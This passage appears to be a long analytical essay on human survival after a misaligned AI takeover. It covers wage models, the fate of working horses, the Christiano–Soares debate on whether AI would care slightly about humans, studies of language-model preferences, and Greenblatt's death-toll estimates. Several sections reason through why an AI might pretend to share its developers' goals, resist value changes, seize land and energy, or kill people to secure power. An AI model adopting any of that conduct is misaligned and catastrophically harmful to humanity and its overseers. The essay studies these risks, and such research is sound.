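Supply might be slow to catch up. Smith points to Rock's law, the observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. However, each generation of factories has produced far more computing power, so computation has still become cheaper. Econlib reports that the cost of running an AI as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

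According to Econlib, physical limits will allow transistor density to improve only about 140-fold. Transistors on current chips repeat about every 48 nanometres, and the smallest possible gate, the part that switches a transistor on and off, is about 0.34 nanometres long. But 140 is a ratio of lengths. If engineers could shrink transistors that much in both length and width, about 20,000 times as many would fit on a chip. They won't achieve all of that, and they may run into other limits first. But even if transistors stop shrinking, an AI could still build more chips.

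### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists have tried to work out what would happen to wages if AI could do every job, which they usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks and rank them by complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. Because the tasks depend on one another, the ones that still need people become bottlenecks, and the people who do them earn well.

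Automation pushes wages down by leaving people with fewer tasks, but new machines and factories push them up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there are always some tasks that machines can't do, and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever.

In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, AI takes over every task within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before the last task is automated, though the economy goes on to grow by 18% a year. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation lowers wages, but many difficult tasks remain, and wages start to recover around the ninth year as investment catches up.

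With the numbers Korinek and Suh use, the wage starts at about 1.4 in the model's units and ends at 0.5, so workers keep a little over a third of their pay. That would be terrible for most people, but it is less severe than the word "collapse" may suggest, since an average American could still buy food.

The result is worse if the economy also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages then end up at about a tenth of where they started, even if a few tasks always remain for people. Korinek and Suh find that society could hold wages up by reserving enough of what they call "nostalgic jobs" for humans, such as priest and judge.

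In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens in the long run if computing power keeps growing. He separates work the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy, from work it can do without, such as hospitality. He argues that AI eventually does every type of essential work, although people may do some of it too. Some inessential work may remain exclusive to people.

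Wages in this model settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. They don't fall to zero, because computing power always has other uses. But they stop rising with the economy, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. On those figures, today's computers match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. If computing power doubled every year, it would match all eight billion human brains in 16 to 23 years.

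Fortune (2026) reported the model's more comforting implication, that most human work may not be important enough to automate, but such work would not pay well. Restrepo explains that it stays with humans because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to make replacing them worthwhile.

In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below what they were before AGI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. In a competitive economy they wouldn't gain by doing this, which means they must already earn at least as much outside the zone. But the workers in the zone would need land and energy, which AIs would also be bidding for. Restrepo notes that people would still come out ahead overall because they own the land and would collect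 the higher rents, but after a takeover they might not own it.

Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the claim that a superior being would find it useful to trade even with ants. If so, the paper also shows how little the superior being would gain. Restrepo says that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and sets the price. In the widget example, a huge population of AI units gives up one widget for each letter it makes, so competing AIs would bid the price of the human's letters up to nearly one widget each. The human would earn almost 4 widgets a day instead of 2. The AIs would be no worse off for trading, but they would gain almost nothing from it.

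### What a wage could buy

Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, is the most pessimistic of these economists about wages. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the chance of this happening at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He uses a standard formula for what an economy produces:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (humans and AIs together), K is machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. If AIs multiply faster than factories and roads can be built, each worker has less to work with and wages fall. Even if factories and roads keep pace, there is less land per worker, which still pushes wages down.

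Better technology can make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI arrives, but he doubts that it can do so for ever. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technological progress slowed, wages would fall towards the cost of maintaining a worker. For AIs that cost would be mainly electricity, and it could be lower than the cost of feeding a person.

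The formula has a further consequence that matters more for survival. In a competitive market, a worker earns a × Y ÷ L, and a unit of land earns c × Y ÷ W in rent. The amount of land that a worker's pay can rent is the first divided by the second:

(a ÷ c) × (W ÷ L)

If AIs made the workforce a thousand times as large, a person's pay would rent a thousandth as much land, whatever the level of technology. An average American's yearly pay now rents roughly 150 hectares of American cropland. A thousandth of that is 0.15 hectares, less than the about 0.2 hectares the world now uses to feed each person. Unless farming had improved, the average American would be slightly short of food, though people might be able to afford far more advanced gadgets than today's. Most of the world would have run short after a much smaller increase in the workforce.

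Farming would probably improve, and factories might make food with far less land. But the most worrying result in the wage models is that AIs wouldn't need to seize farmland, because they could outbid people for it.

Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Pay for office and other mental work is 11.5% lower, while pay in other jobs grows faster. People in that scenario are still scarce and still do much that machines can't, so we can infer little from it about wages once that is no longer true.

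### What happened to working horses

Horses have already been through something like this. *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, from The Geography of Transport Systems, quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on working horses in England. Their number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, long after railways had taken over long-distance haulage and steam engines had taken over driving machinery. Horses still ploughed fields and pulled wagons and canal boats. Then the internal combustion engine arrived, and by 1924 there were fewer than two million.

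The same thing happened on American farms. According to Southeast AgNet (2026), there were about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and more than 25 million horses and mules. By 1954 there were 4.69 million tractors and about 4.1 million horses and mules. On average, each additional tractor replaced nearly five animals.

*Learning more from horse employment history* describes demand for horses as rising until something came along that could replace them generally. Anyone studying horses in 1901 could have said that machines had always created more work for them. The paper also gives a simple model of human work, in which some technology makes people more productive and some replaces them completely. In this model, if the first kind improves by 1 or 2% a year and the second by more than 10%, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

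Comparative advantage never stopped applying to horses. Clark says there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed."

Not every horse was slaughtered once its work no longer covered its upkeep, though. Its fate depended on whether its owner was fond of it. The number of horses on American farms fell by about 5% a year, roughly the rate you would expect if owners stopped breeding them and let the old ones die. Some were slaughtered, and in the 1920s an Illinois company began to sell canned horse meat as dog food. But the United States now has more than six million horses again, most of them kept for pleasure.

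The comparison between horses and humans fails in two important ways. Horses owned nothing, so a horse without work had no hay unless somebody gave it some. A horse that owned a field could have fed itself without working. Horses also could not vote, whereas people who lost their jobs to machines could elect a government that taxed the machines' owners. Retired people in rich countries already live without working, mostly on savings and pensions.

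Both differences depend on people keeping their rights. A takeover would end voting or make it meaningless, and people would keep their property only if the AIs chose to respect it. So although the horse comparison is a poor guide to ordinary automation, it is a better guide to life after a takeover.

### Jobs that people want people to do

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why people might still have work when machines can do everything better. The first is comparative advantage, though he cautions, like Barnett, that the work might not pay enough to live on.

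Susskind's second reason is that people sometimes care how a thing is done as well as how it turns out. Computers have been beating the world's best chess players since 1997, yet by 2022 human chess was more popular than it had been for half a century. People want to see what a human can achieve. They may also want a hand-carved table, or a nurse who can feel some of what they are going through. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, gives the "relational sector" as one of the first candidates for what will stay scarce. This is work where the customer is paying partly for human contact.

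His third reason is moral. Many people think a human ought to make certain decisions, such as whether to send someone to prison, even if a machine would make them more accurately.

Susskind doubts that either of these limits would hold indefinitely. Tastes change, and a patient who prefers a human doctor today may feel differently if an AI doctor is far more likely to cure her. Moral objections are firmer only if they don't depend on how good the results are.

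Both limits also depend on human customers with money, or human voters. An AI that had taken over would have little reason to pay to watch us play chess, unless it was curious about us or fond of us. People could still entertain, nurse and judge one another, and this could make up a large part of a human economy. But a village where everyone cuts each other's hair still needs food. The villagers can live like this indefinitely if they own the fields, but otherwise they have to sell something to whoever owns them.

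### Living on property

Barnett says his prediction about wages does not mean that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further and expect most people to be much better off even as wages collapse, because investment income would rise so much. Restrepo suggests that governments could tax the owners of computing power and pay everyone an income, or treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share out the returns.

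In the widget example, whether people can eat depends on what they own. The energy that feeds one human can also run two AI units, so it would rent for up to 200 widgets a day. Someone who owned that much energy would have to use all of it to eat. Someone who owned twice as much could eat and also collect up to 200 widgets a day in rent. Someone who owned nothing could earn at most 4 widgets a day by typing letters, but would need up to 200 to buy food.

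What a person owned would also matter. In Barnett's formula, the rent on land rises in proportion to the economy's total output, so people who owned enough farmland would be safe however large the AI economy became. People who owned other things would be safe only if their income kept up with the price of food.

All of this would work best if humans stayed in charge. After a takeover, it would depend on whether the AIs respected human property. If they didn't, owning shares would protect humans no better than their treaty protected the Lakota.

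### Unprofitable or killed

Most efficiency arguments are about whether humans would be worth employing. Machines that do the same work for less would replace human workers, just as tractors replaced horses, and in the wage models people's pay stops keeping up with the economy. I find this convincing for the long run, if AI can learn every job. But it shows only that a purely selfish employer would not hire us at a wage we could live on, which is already true of a retired bus driver.

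Only the argument about upkeep gives an AI a reason to harm people who ask nothing of it. An AI could gain by taking the land and energy that keep humans alive, and trade with humans would probably be worth less to it than those resources. This is a sound objection to the view that comparative advantage alone will protect us.

How much an AI would gain by taking the energy that feeds humans depends on how much it already has. If the energy that feeds one person could run two AI units, the energy that feeds all eight billion people could run 16 billion. That could double the output of an AI with only 16 billion units, but would add just one part in a billion to the output of an AI with a billion times as many, most of them in space.

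Even the larger gain would lead an AI to kill humans only if it had no reason to hold back. Efficiency is measured against a goal, so it can't show whether the AI has such a reason. Calling humans an inefficient use of land assumes that having them around is not one of the AI's goals. Keeping giraffes in a zoo is an inefficient way to produce meat, but that is no reason to replace them if the goal is to have living giraffes. If an AI even slightly wanted the people alive today to go on living, it could look for ways to house and feed them with fewer resources, but replacing them with something else would not achieve that goal.

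## Would an AI care about humans a little?

Paul Christiano and Nate Soares have debated whether an AI would have even a slight wish to keep living humans around. The debate began in 2023 in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a post where Soares warned that an AI won't want a rich and varied future just because it is clever. Christiano didn't dispute that, but he objected to what he saw as Soares and Yudkowsky's repeated claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

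### The only clever species so far

Christiano asks what share of its resources an AI would spend on helping weaker beings that already exist to get what they want. People like to see cows in a field, but they also care a little whether those cows get what they want. An AI with only the first preference could replace the cows with something prettier. Christiano thinks humans spend well over a millionth of their resources on such help. A billionth might be enough to keep people alive, while an AI that spent only a trillionth might store their brains instead.

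Christiano reads Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would fall below a trillionth. He finds that confidence striking because such an AI would be at least a million times less kind than humans, the only clever species anyone has observed.

One objection to predicting that AIs will be kind because humans are is that every species might think its own peculiarities are universal. For example, it would be a mistake to predict that AIs will like art because humans do, since we thought to ask about art only because we happen to like it. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it, even if the species wasn't kind itself, so their own kindness isn't why humans ask the question.

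A preference this weak would also be hard to remove by training. Training changes a model where its behaviour scores badly, and a preference that governs a billionth of what an AI does would hardly ever affect a score. Whether the AI had the preference would therefore depend mostly on chance, and an AI with many varied preferences would have many chances to end up with it.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from an unusual history. Our ancestors had to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of their relatives, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano counts about ten such causes in Yudkowsky's explanation. He thinks the length of the list makes kindness look less like a fluke, because a species that lacked some of these causes would probably have others. AIs have some of their own, since they learn by imitating people, many of whom are kind, and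 developers reward them for treating people well.

Christiano finds another reply more convincing. Evolution shaped human motives before people were clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them. Developers keep training AIs as the AIs get cleverer, so training could eventually remove any kindness that lowered their scores. This might happen to an AI trained to win hard negotiations, but it is less likely with one trained to answer patients' questions.

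Christiano's argument is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that an AI would care about us at least a little, but a weaker reason to expect it, because the argument relies on a sample of one species and nobody knows how closely an AI's motives would resemble ours.

### Seven ways to give people what they want

Soares doubts that even humans care in the way Christiano describes. He says he might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if he could spend it on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI with a slight interest in people might similarly prefer to turn them into something it liked better.

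Christiano thinks most people would be more considerate than this. If they tried to help some creatures and the creatures hated it, they would try something else. Humans could also tell an AI what they wanted, which fish can't do.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI picks up a weak preference for "free people getting what they want". They give seven examples of how it might satisfy this preference with a millionth or a billionth of the universe. The last column of the table, which is not part of their list, covers whether the outcome would be different if the AI also respected people's refusals.

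| What the AI does | What happens to people | Would respecting refusals prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Grants anybody's wish, within a budget | Somebody wishes for the end of humanity | Yes, because nearly everyone else would refuse |
| Separates people and grants each of them wishes | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives | Partly: they could refuse to be apart, but might still wish badly |
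| Builds a small world and satisfies every desire, including spite | Cruelty fills the world | Yes, because the victims would refuse |
| Governs by the values of the 2020s | Their descendants outgrow the rules | Yes |
| Lets people change but steers them towards its own tastes | They become something we would find twisted | Not if they fail to notice |
| Counts nearly all living things as people | Nematodes, which are tiny worms, get a paradise | No |
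| Turns everyone into uploads and leaves them alone | Whoever masters the simulated world first rules it permanently | Partly: they could refuse uploading |

Soil contains roughly 4 × 10²⁰ nematodes, more than 50 billion for each human, so an AI that gave every animal an equal share would leave almost nothing for people.

An AI that respected people's refusals would avoid three of the seven outcomes and soften two more. Its values may therefore not need to be as exact as the variety of failures suggests, since it wouldn't need a separate safeguard against each one. Christiano similarly points out that people who try to respect others' wishes usually let them run their own lives.

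Soares worries more about help that people would accept one step at a time than about help they would refuse. They might approve of each step and still end up with a outcome they would have hated at the start. He gives the example of some teenagers, who hold foolish philosophies and might make them permanent if they could. This is a serious danger, but people who slowly ruined their own civilisation would at least have survived the takeover. Soares said during the exchange that it had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep humans and warp them instead of killing them.

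### A nearly right wish and a weak one

An AI might share most human values, or it might share all of them but give them little weight. Yudkowsky and Soares think people often confuse these two cases. In one of their examples, an AI has every human value except a taste for novelty, so it works out the best possible day and makes everyone live it over and over. Lacking a single value can ruin the whole outcome, whereas an AI that gave all human values a little weight could still use a small share of its resources to give people good lives.

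A little algebra shows when a weak wish would be enough. Suppose an AI gives a weight *w* to the survival and welfare of the people now alive, and 1 − *w* to everything else. Suppose also that looking after them takes a share *c* of its resources, and that it values everything else in proportion to the resources it can spend on it. If it spares people, it gains *w* and loses (1 − *w*) × *c*. It therefore spares them if

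*w* > (1 − *w*) × *c*

When *w* and *c* are both tiny, 1 − *w* is nearly 1, so a weight of at least *c* is enough. If sparing people took a billionth of the AI's resources, a weight of a billionth would be enough.

A slight preference for looking after existing humans can be enough to protect them, because there are only about eight billion of them and the AI can satisfy that preference completely before pursuing its other goals. If the AI instead wanted as many happy people as possible, a slight preference might achieve nothing, because each extra unit of resources would do more for its stronger preferences and it would spend every unit on those.

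Caring more wouldn't help humans if the AI cared about the wrong thing. Soares illustrates this in a 2023 parable, which he and Yudkowsky reprint in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. An AI burns every human for fuel, then fills galaxies with vaguely human-shaped puppets whose dances satisfy drives it picked up in training. Nobody watches the puppets, and the AI feels nothing. This AI has devoted nearly everything it owns to something a little like humanity.

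Christiano imagines an AI that cares about the people alive today. Puppets would not satisfy such an AI, but it could still be mistaken about what is good for people, so the danger is more that it would run the human world badly than that it would leave a world without people.

### Whether the wish would last

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and posts there as habryka, expects that a very powerful mind would give up this sort of kindness after examining it. He sees no good reason to favour beings who happened to be alive in 2022 over all the beings who could exist instead. He says that after enough thought he would probably rather help whichever possible beings seemed best. An AI that reasoned like this would drop its attachment to existing people, who would then lose their advantage over puppets.

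Christiano doubts that humans would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had longer to think. Ordinary attachments support his view. For example, parents may accept that a different child would have been happier, but they don't want to exchange the one they have.

Another commenter argued that an AI with some kindness would avoid any reflection that would destroy that kindness. Habryka answered that the process might seem reasonable to the AI and horrify only us. He has seen something like this in people who have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter, which horrifies him but evidently not them.

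Someone else replied to Habryka that many choices would be good under any version of kindness an AI ended up with. People who want to help fish might disagree about whether to give them pleasure or good living conditions, but both groups would want clean water. Similarly, letting people live in peace would satisfy many theories of what is good for people. But it would not satisfy Habryka's own theory if the AI could use the same resources for beings it thought better.

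Competition between AIs could remove an AI's slight concern for humans more directly, because devoting even a few resources to humans would slow its growth. A patient AI could avoid this by behaving exactly like its rivals until it was secure and being kind afterwards, but there might be no humans left by then.

Human writing could also give an AI a slight preference for cruelty. If a tiny preference is enough to make an AI save people because saving them takes so few resources, a tiny cruel preference could be enough to make it torment them. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness wouldn't also take a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in power over others. Christiano thinks AIs gain less from spite during training than humans did during evolution, but he accepts that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want.

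### How people treat weaker animals

Christiano and his critics both argue from how humans treat animals, and the comparison has spread beyond LessWrong. Rise for Animals' *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?* (2026) reports an interview in which a news anchor told Soares that she doesn't hate the ants in her kitchen but doesn't think twice about poisoning them, because she doesn't want them there.

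Some people care a lot about some animals. Americans spend about $150 billion a year on their pets, or half of 1% of GDP. The world's dogs weigh about 20 million tonnes, roughly as much as all wild land mammals, according to a 2023 estimate by Greenspoon and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute.

In the same estimate, livestock weigh about 630 million tonnes, thirty times as much as those wild mammals. According to *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), people kill more than 70 billion farmed land animals and over 100 billion farmed fish a year. That is about 21 animals a year for every human alive. Most of the land animals spend their lives in crowded sheds.

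People have also set some of the world aside for wildlife. The UN Environment Programme counted 17.6% of land and 8.4% of the sea as protected in 2024. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, and its partners estimated in 2020 that the world spends $124 billion to $143 billion a year on conserving nature. That is about one part in 650 of the world economy, or about 1,500 times the millionth that Christiano mentions.

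Christiano is therefore right that humans give up a noticeable share of their resources for weaker creatures, although some of that spending also protects water supplies and fisheries. But the same estimate found that governments spend two to four times as much on farming, fishing and forestry subsidies that damage nature. A critic of Christiano argued on LessWrong that a small kind preference protects nobody if larger preferences work against it.

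When people profit from an animal, caring about it usually improves its life only a little. The European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens in 2012. Europeans cared enough to pass the law, but most also wanted cheap eggs. The smallest cage still allowed gives each hen 750 square centimetres, up from 550, an increase of about a third of a sheet of A4 paper.

Whales did better because killing them stopped being profitable. Whalers had reduced the humpbacks of the western South Atlantic to about 450 by the 1950s. In 1982 governments agreed to stop commercial whaling, and that population is now about 25,000. People had become much fonder of whales by 1982, but vegetable oils and petroleum had also replaced whale oil in margarine and machinery. Modest affection was enough to protect whales once few people had a reason to kill them.

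Rise for Animals fears that AIs will farm humans as humans farm chickens. An AI would do that only if it had a lasting use for human bodies or labour, and it probably wouldn't have one once it had good robots. Humans would then be more like wild land mammals, which lost most of their numbers partly because people wanted the land they lived on. Conservationists had to fight for every reserve because farmers wanted the same land. An AI still confined to the Earth would be similarly tempted to take the land humans live on.

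A commenter on Soares's post hates factory farming and would spend much of his wealth to end it, but he says he wouldn't mind a future without chickens. His view is consistent with Christiano's argument, because a person can want every living hen to have a good life without wanting any more hens. If an AI had that attitude toward humans, people alive today might live very comfortably but have no grandchildren.

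### What language models prefer

People often excuse their treatment of animals by saying that humans are more intelligent. Sam Tucker of Open Paws, quoted by Rise for Animals, is particularly worried that an AI could learn this excuse and apply it to us.

Jotautaitė and colleagues found some evidence that models have learnt a related principle. They gave seven language models a set of dilemmas that psychologists had already given to 296 Americans. In each dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same illness, and there is only enough medicine for one. Each patient has either high or low mental abilities, but both can suffer equally. The Americans favoured the human every time. When the two patients had equal abilities, all seven models were indifferent between them. When the chimpanzee had greater abilities, five models chose to save the chimpanzee and two were indifferent.

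An AI that ranked lives by mental ability would presumably put itself and other AIs far above humans. It might still look after us, as most people who rank themselves above dogs look after their dogs. But this finding eases only the worry that an AI would be prejudiced against other species, and it is a little alarming if the AI thinks much better than we do.

In another test, the same models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save. They nearly always saved one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, and favoured humans more strongly than either adults or children did. The researchers suggest that the models may have assumed that humans have greater abilities, which would make the two results consistent.

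The models also seem to have absorbed ordinary attitudes to farming. Jotautaitė and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. They checked the statements by hand and showed 1,003 of them to 17 models. On average, the models identified 86% of the statements as discrimination against animals but rated only 34% as morally wrong. They rated fur as wrong more often than meat, as many Western people do. Newer and more capable models were not consistently more critical. Four models were also asked to continue sentences about killing or eating animals. They complied for 59% of the sentences about pigs, cows and chickens but refused 95% of those about cats, dogs and dolphins.

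These tests have several weaknesses. The models may have used mental ability because it was the most prominent difference between the patients. The psychologists' questions were probably in the models' training data, and recent models may recognise that they are being tested and answer more virtuously. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Other researchers have tried to work out what models value without asking them directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose the one they preferred. They presented each pair in both orders because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. If a model's choices contradict one another, no scale of values can describe them. The largest models were surprisingly consistent. They preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the sets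 of three outcomes that the researchers checked.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's choices:

U = *a* × ln N + *b*

Here U is how much the model values saving N people of a certain kind, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit its answers. These values can be used to calculate how many people of one kind the model would exchange for one of another. By this measure, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some humans. When asked openly, the model may deny that it prefers one country's people to another's.

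The exchange rates may be less alarming than they sound. If *a* is the same for both countries, a rate of ten to one means that the two values of *b* differ by *a* × ln 10, or 2.3 × *a*, which is also the difference in utility between saving ten Americans and saving one. So if the number of people saved has little effect on a model's choices, even a slight preference for Japan will produce a very large exchange rate. Models that must answer A or B also cannot indicate that all lives matter equally.

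More encouragingly, as models got larger, their preferences moved away from gaining power by force. Larger models also objected more to having their values changed, which would be good or bad news depending on whether they cared about people.

Models may also favour one another even when welfare isn't mentioned. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested for what they call AI–AI bias by giving models two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a human and one by an AI. The models chose the AI's version more often than a small group of human judges did. The models may simply prefer a familiar style. But if AIs came to handle most hiring and buying, the same preference could put people at a disadvantage even if no AI wished them harm.

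### Why answers may not predict conduct

In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 47% of American adults said they would support a ban on slaughterhouses, but only about one American in twenty is a vegetarian. Most who supported the ban were probably sincere, but the survey didn't require them to give up meat.

A language model that chooses between two sinking boats has even less at stake, because neither choice uses up anything it wants. An AI in control of the world would have to decide whether to keep giving people land and energy that it could use for something else. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models picked the option they valued most in over 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. This shows that the models' preferences have some influence on what they write, but not how they would act in a real fire.

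Training can also change a model's preferences quickly. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model to agree with a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly on questions it had not seen rose from 73% to 91%. A company could therefore teach a model kinder preferences, but later training for another purpose might remove them just as easily.

Much of the apparent kindness of today's models comes from imitating human writing. Companies now also train them by trial and error on tasks with measurable results. If that became the main kind of training, an AI might still understand human kindness but no longer imitate it.

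We also can't assume that an AI that took over would be typical. It would be misaligned by definition, so its training must have gone wrong. If it had learnt a distorted version of what its developers wanted, some concern for people might survive. If it had acquired an unrelated goal and only pretended to share theirs, its kind answers would have been part of the pretence. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares comes from which of these mistakes they expect, and the experiments don't yet let us distinguish between them.

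### Payment from other civilisations

An AI with no kindness at all might spare humans because somebody else would reward it for doing so. In the letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti suggests that aliens might learn how an AI had treated its makers and refuse to trust one that had killed them. Chakrabarti also appeals to an interpretation of quantum physics in which the universe keeps splitting into branches. Humans in some branches may have built an AI that does what they want, and they might be willing to reward AIs that spare people in less fortunate branches.

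The branches couldn't communicate, so each side would have to predict what the other would do. Suppose an AI in our branch wants paperclips. The successful humans could make some paperclips in their own branch if they predicted that the AI would spare us. If the AI predicted this and cared about paperclips everywhere, it would have a reason to spare us, although it would never see the paperclips they made. Philosophers and AI theorists call this acausal trade, because neither side can affect the other.

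Humans might not have to offer much. Suppose they keep control in one branch out of ten, all ten are the same size, and sparing people would take a billionth of each AI's resources. Humans in the branch they control would then have to offer a little more than nine billionths of their own resources. If humans kept control in only one branch in a million, they would have to offer about a thousandth, which is a lot to give strangers.

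Soares's main objection is that few would give up resources to save us in particular. The universe may contain an enormous number of creatures to rescue, so he sees no reason why distant aliens would choose humans. This objection is strong against relying on aliens but weaker against relying on humans in other branches, who would share our history and might have lost the same friends. Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning could matter more to our survival than an AI's own kindness.

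However, a payment might not keep anyone alive. Yudkowsky sometimes mentions the possibility that an AI would store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later. Scans of our brains would be enough for that. A buyer who wanted people to keep living on Earth would have to make that a condition of the payment.

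## How many people would survive? Deaths in the takeover and the published estimates

An AI that slightly preferred to keep people alive might still kill billions of them before it had won, because sparing them while they could still defeat it might put everything it wants at risk. After a complete victory, sparing everyone might take only a billionth of a patient AI's future resources.

### Killing in order to win

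Suppose an AI values the lives of everyone now alive at a millionth of everything else it wants. By its own standards, killing them would be worthwhile if this raised its chance of winning by more than about one in a million. An AI certain to win would gain nothing by killing them. But if killing them raised its chance from 60% to 65%, the gain would be 50,000 times the loss. An AI would spare people in that case only if it valued their lives at least about a twentieth as much as everything else it wants.

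A weaker AI has more reason to kill, because its victory is less certain. Greenblatt writes in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research that a very weak wish to keep people alive could be enough to protect them from the AI's industrial expansion, but would probably save few of them during the takeover. Keeping people alive might have to be one of the AI's main aims for more to survive the takeover.

Once the AI had seized most but not all of the power, it might still kill most of the remaining humans to secure its position if they posed a small threat. The risk also increases with the number of AIs. If five AIs tried to seize power independently, and each had a 10% chance of being in a position where mass killing would help it, there would be a 41% chance that at least one would be in that position.

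Failed takeover attempts can also kill people. One AI might kill many people and lose, and another might succeed a few years later. Greenblatt includes deaths from the failed attempt in his estimate, but only if a takeover eventually follows. He also points out that measures that fail to prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce deaths along the way.

An AI might also have reasons to kill as few people as possible, since killing provokes resistance and human allies may be useful for a time. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities that hated the Aztecs. He needed those allies, and Spain later rewarded the Tlaxcalans with special privileges. But over the following century, European diseases killed a large part of Mexico's population, including the allies, even though the Spaniards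 wanted living workers. An AI that wanted to keep its allies alive might likewise kill many of them by accident.

Greenblatt says that human coups partly persuaded him to expect fewer deaths. Most coups kill a small fraction of the population, and plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Critics replied that plotters want people to rule over, while an AI would not need any. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off oil or minerals also need very few of their citizens. This is only a partial answer, because those rulers still need guards and engineers, whom an AI with enough robots would not need.

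He has a better argument from *AI 2027*, where the AIs gain power by winning people's trust. Killing large numbers of people earlier in that story would have risked a strong response, and by the time the AIs do kill nearly everyone, the killing hardly affects their hold on power. An AI that could win by being patient would have little reason to start a war. Even in a war, killing 90% of people might not help it much more than killing 30%.

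Overall, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it would kill everyone.

### How Greenblatt's estimate works

Overall, he estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance that humans go extinct, and about 50% of people die "in expectation". The second figure is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. For example, an even chance that everyone dies or nobody does would also give 50%.

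The totals depend on Greenblatt's broad definition of death, which includes being rewired without consent and being uploaded against one's will, unless the person would accept the upload on reflection. His limit for extinction is 300 years, so it would count as extinction if a few thousand people survived but their descendants died out after two centuries. The estimate covers only deaths, not lives that are as bad as death or worse.

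Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion:

1. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small reason to keep people alive at 85%. The reason might be its own concern for them or a payment from somebody else.
2. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small reason would not be enough, for instance because the AI is impatient or racing against rivals. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%.
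3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares a good deal more, giving people's survival over a thousandth of the weight. This reduces the 20% to about 15%, and 85% of 85% is 72%.
4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. Averaged over all outcomes, it kills about 30% of people. Half of that average comes from extinction, and the rest comes about equally from outcomes where a large share of people die, but not everyone, and outcomes where a smaller share die.

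The AI might also want to kill people as an end in itself or as part of a threat. Humans are so prominent in training that an AI might end up with a strange preference about what happens to them. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on less specific ones.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
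| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that it kills a large share of people |
| A wish to kill or drastically alter people | 4% | A further 4% chance that it kills many |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people on average, including the cases where everyone dies |

The chances of extinction add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. The correct total is between 19% and 23%, because the 5% applies only if industrial expansion does not kill everyone, and some of the other cases may overlap. The difference hardly matters for guesses this rough.

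In the 75% of cases where humans avoid extinction, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so the expected death toll is about 51% of people, or four billion.

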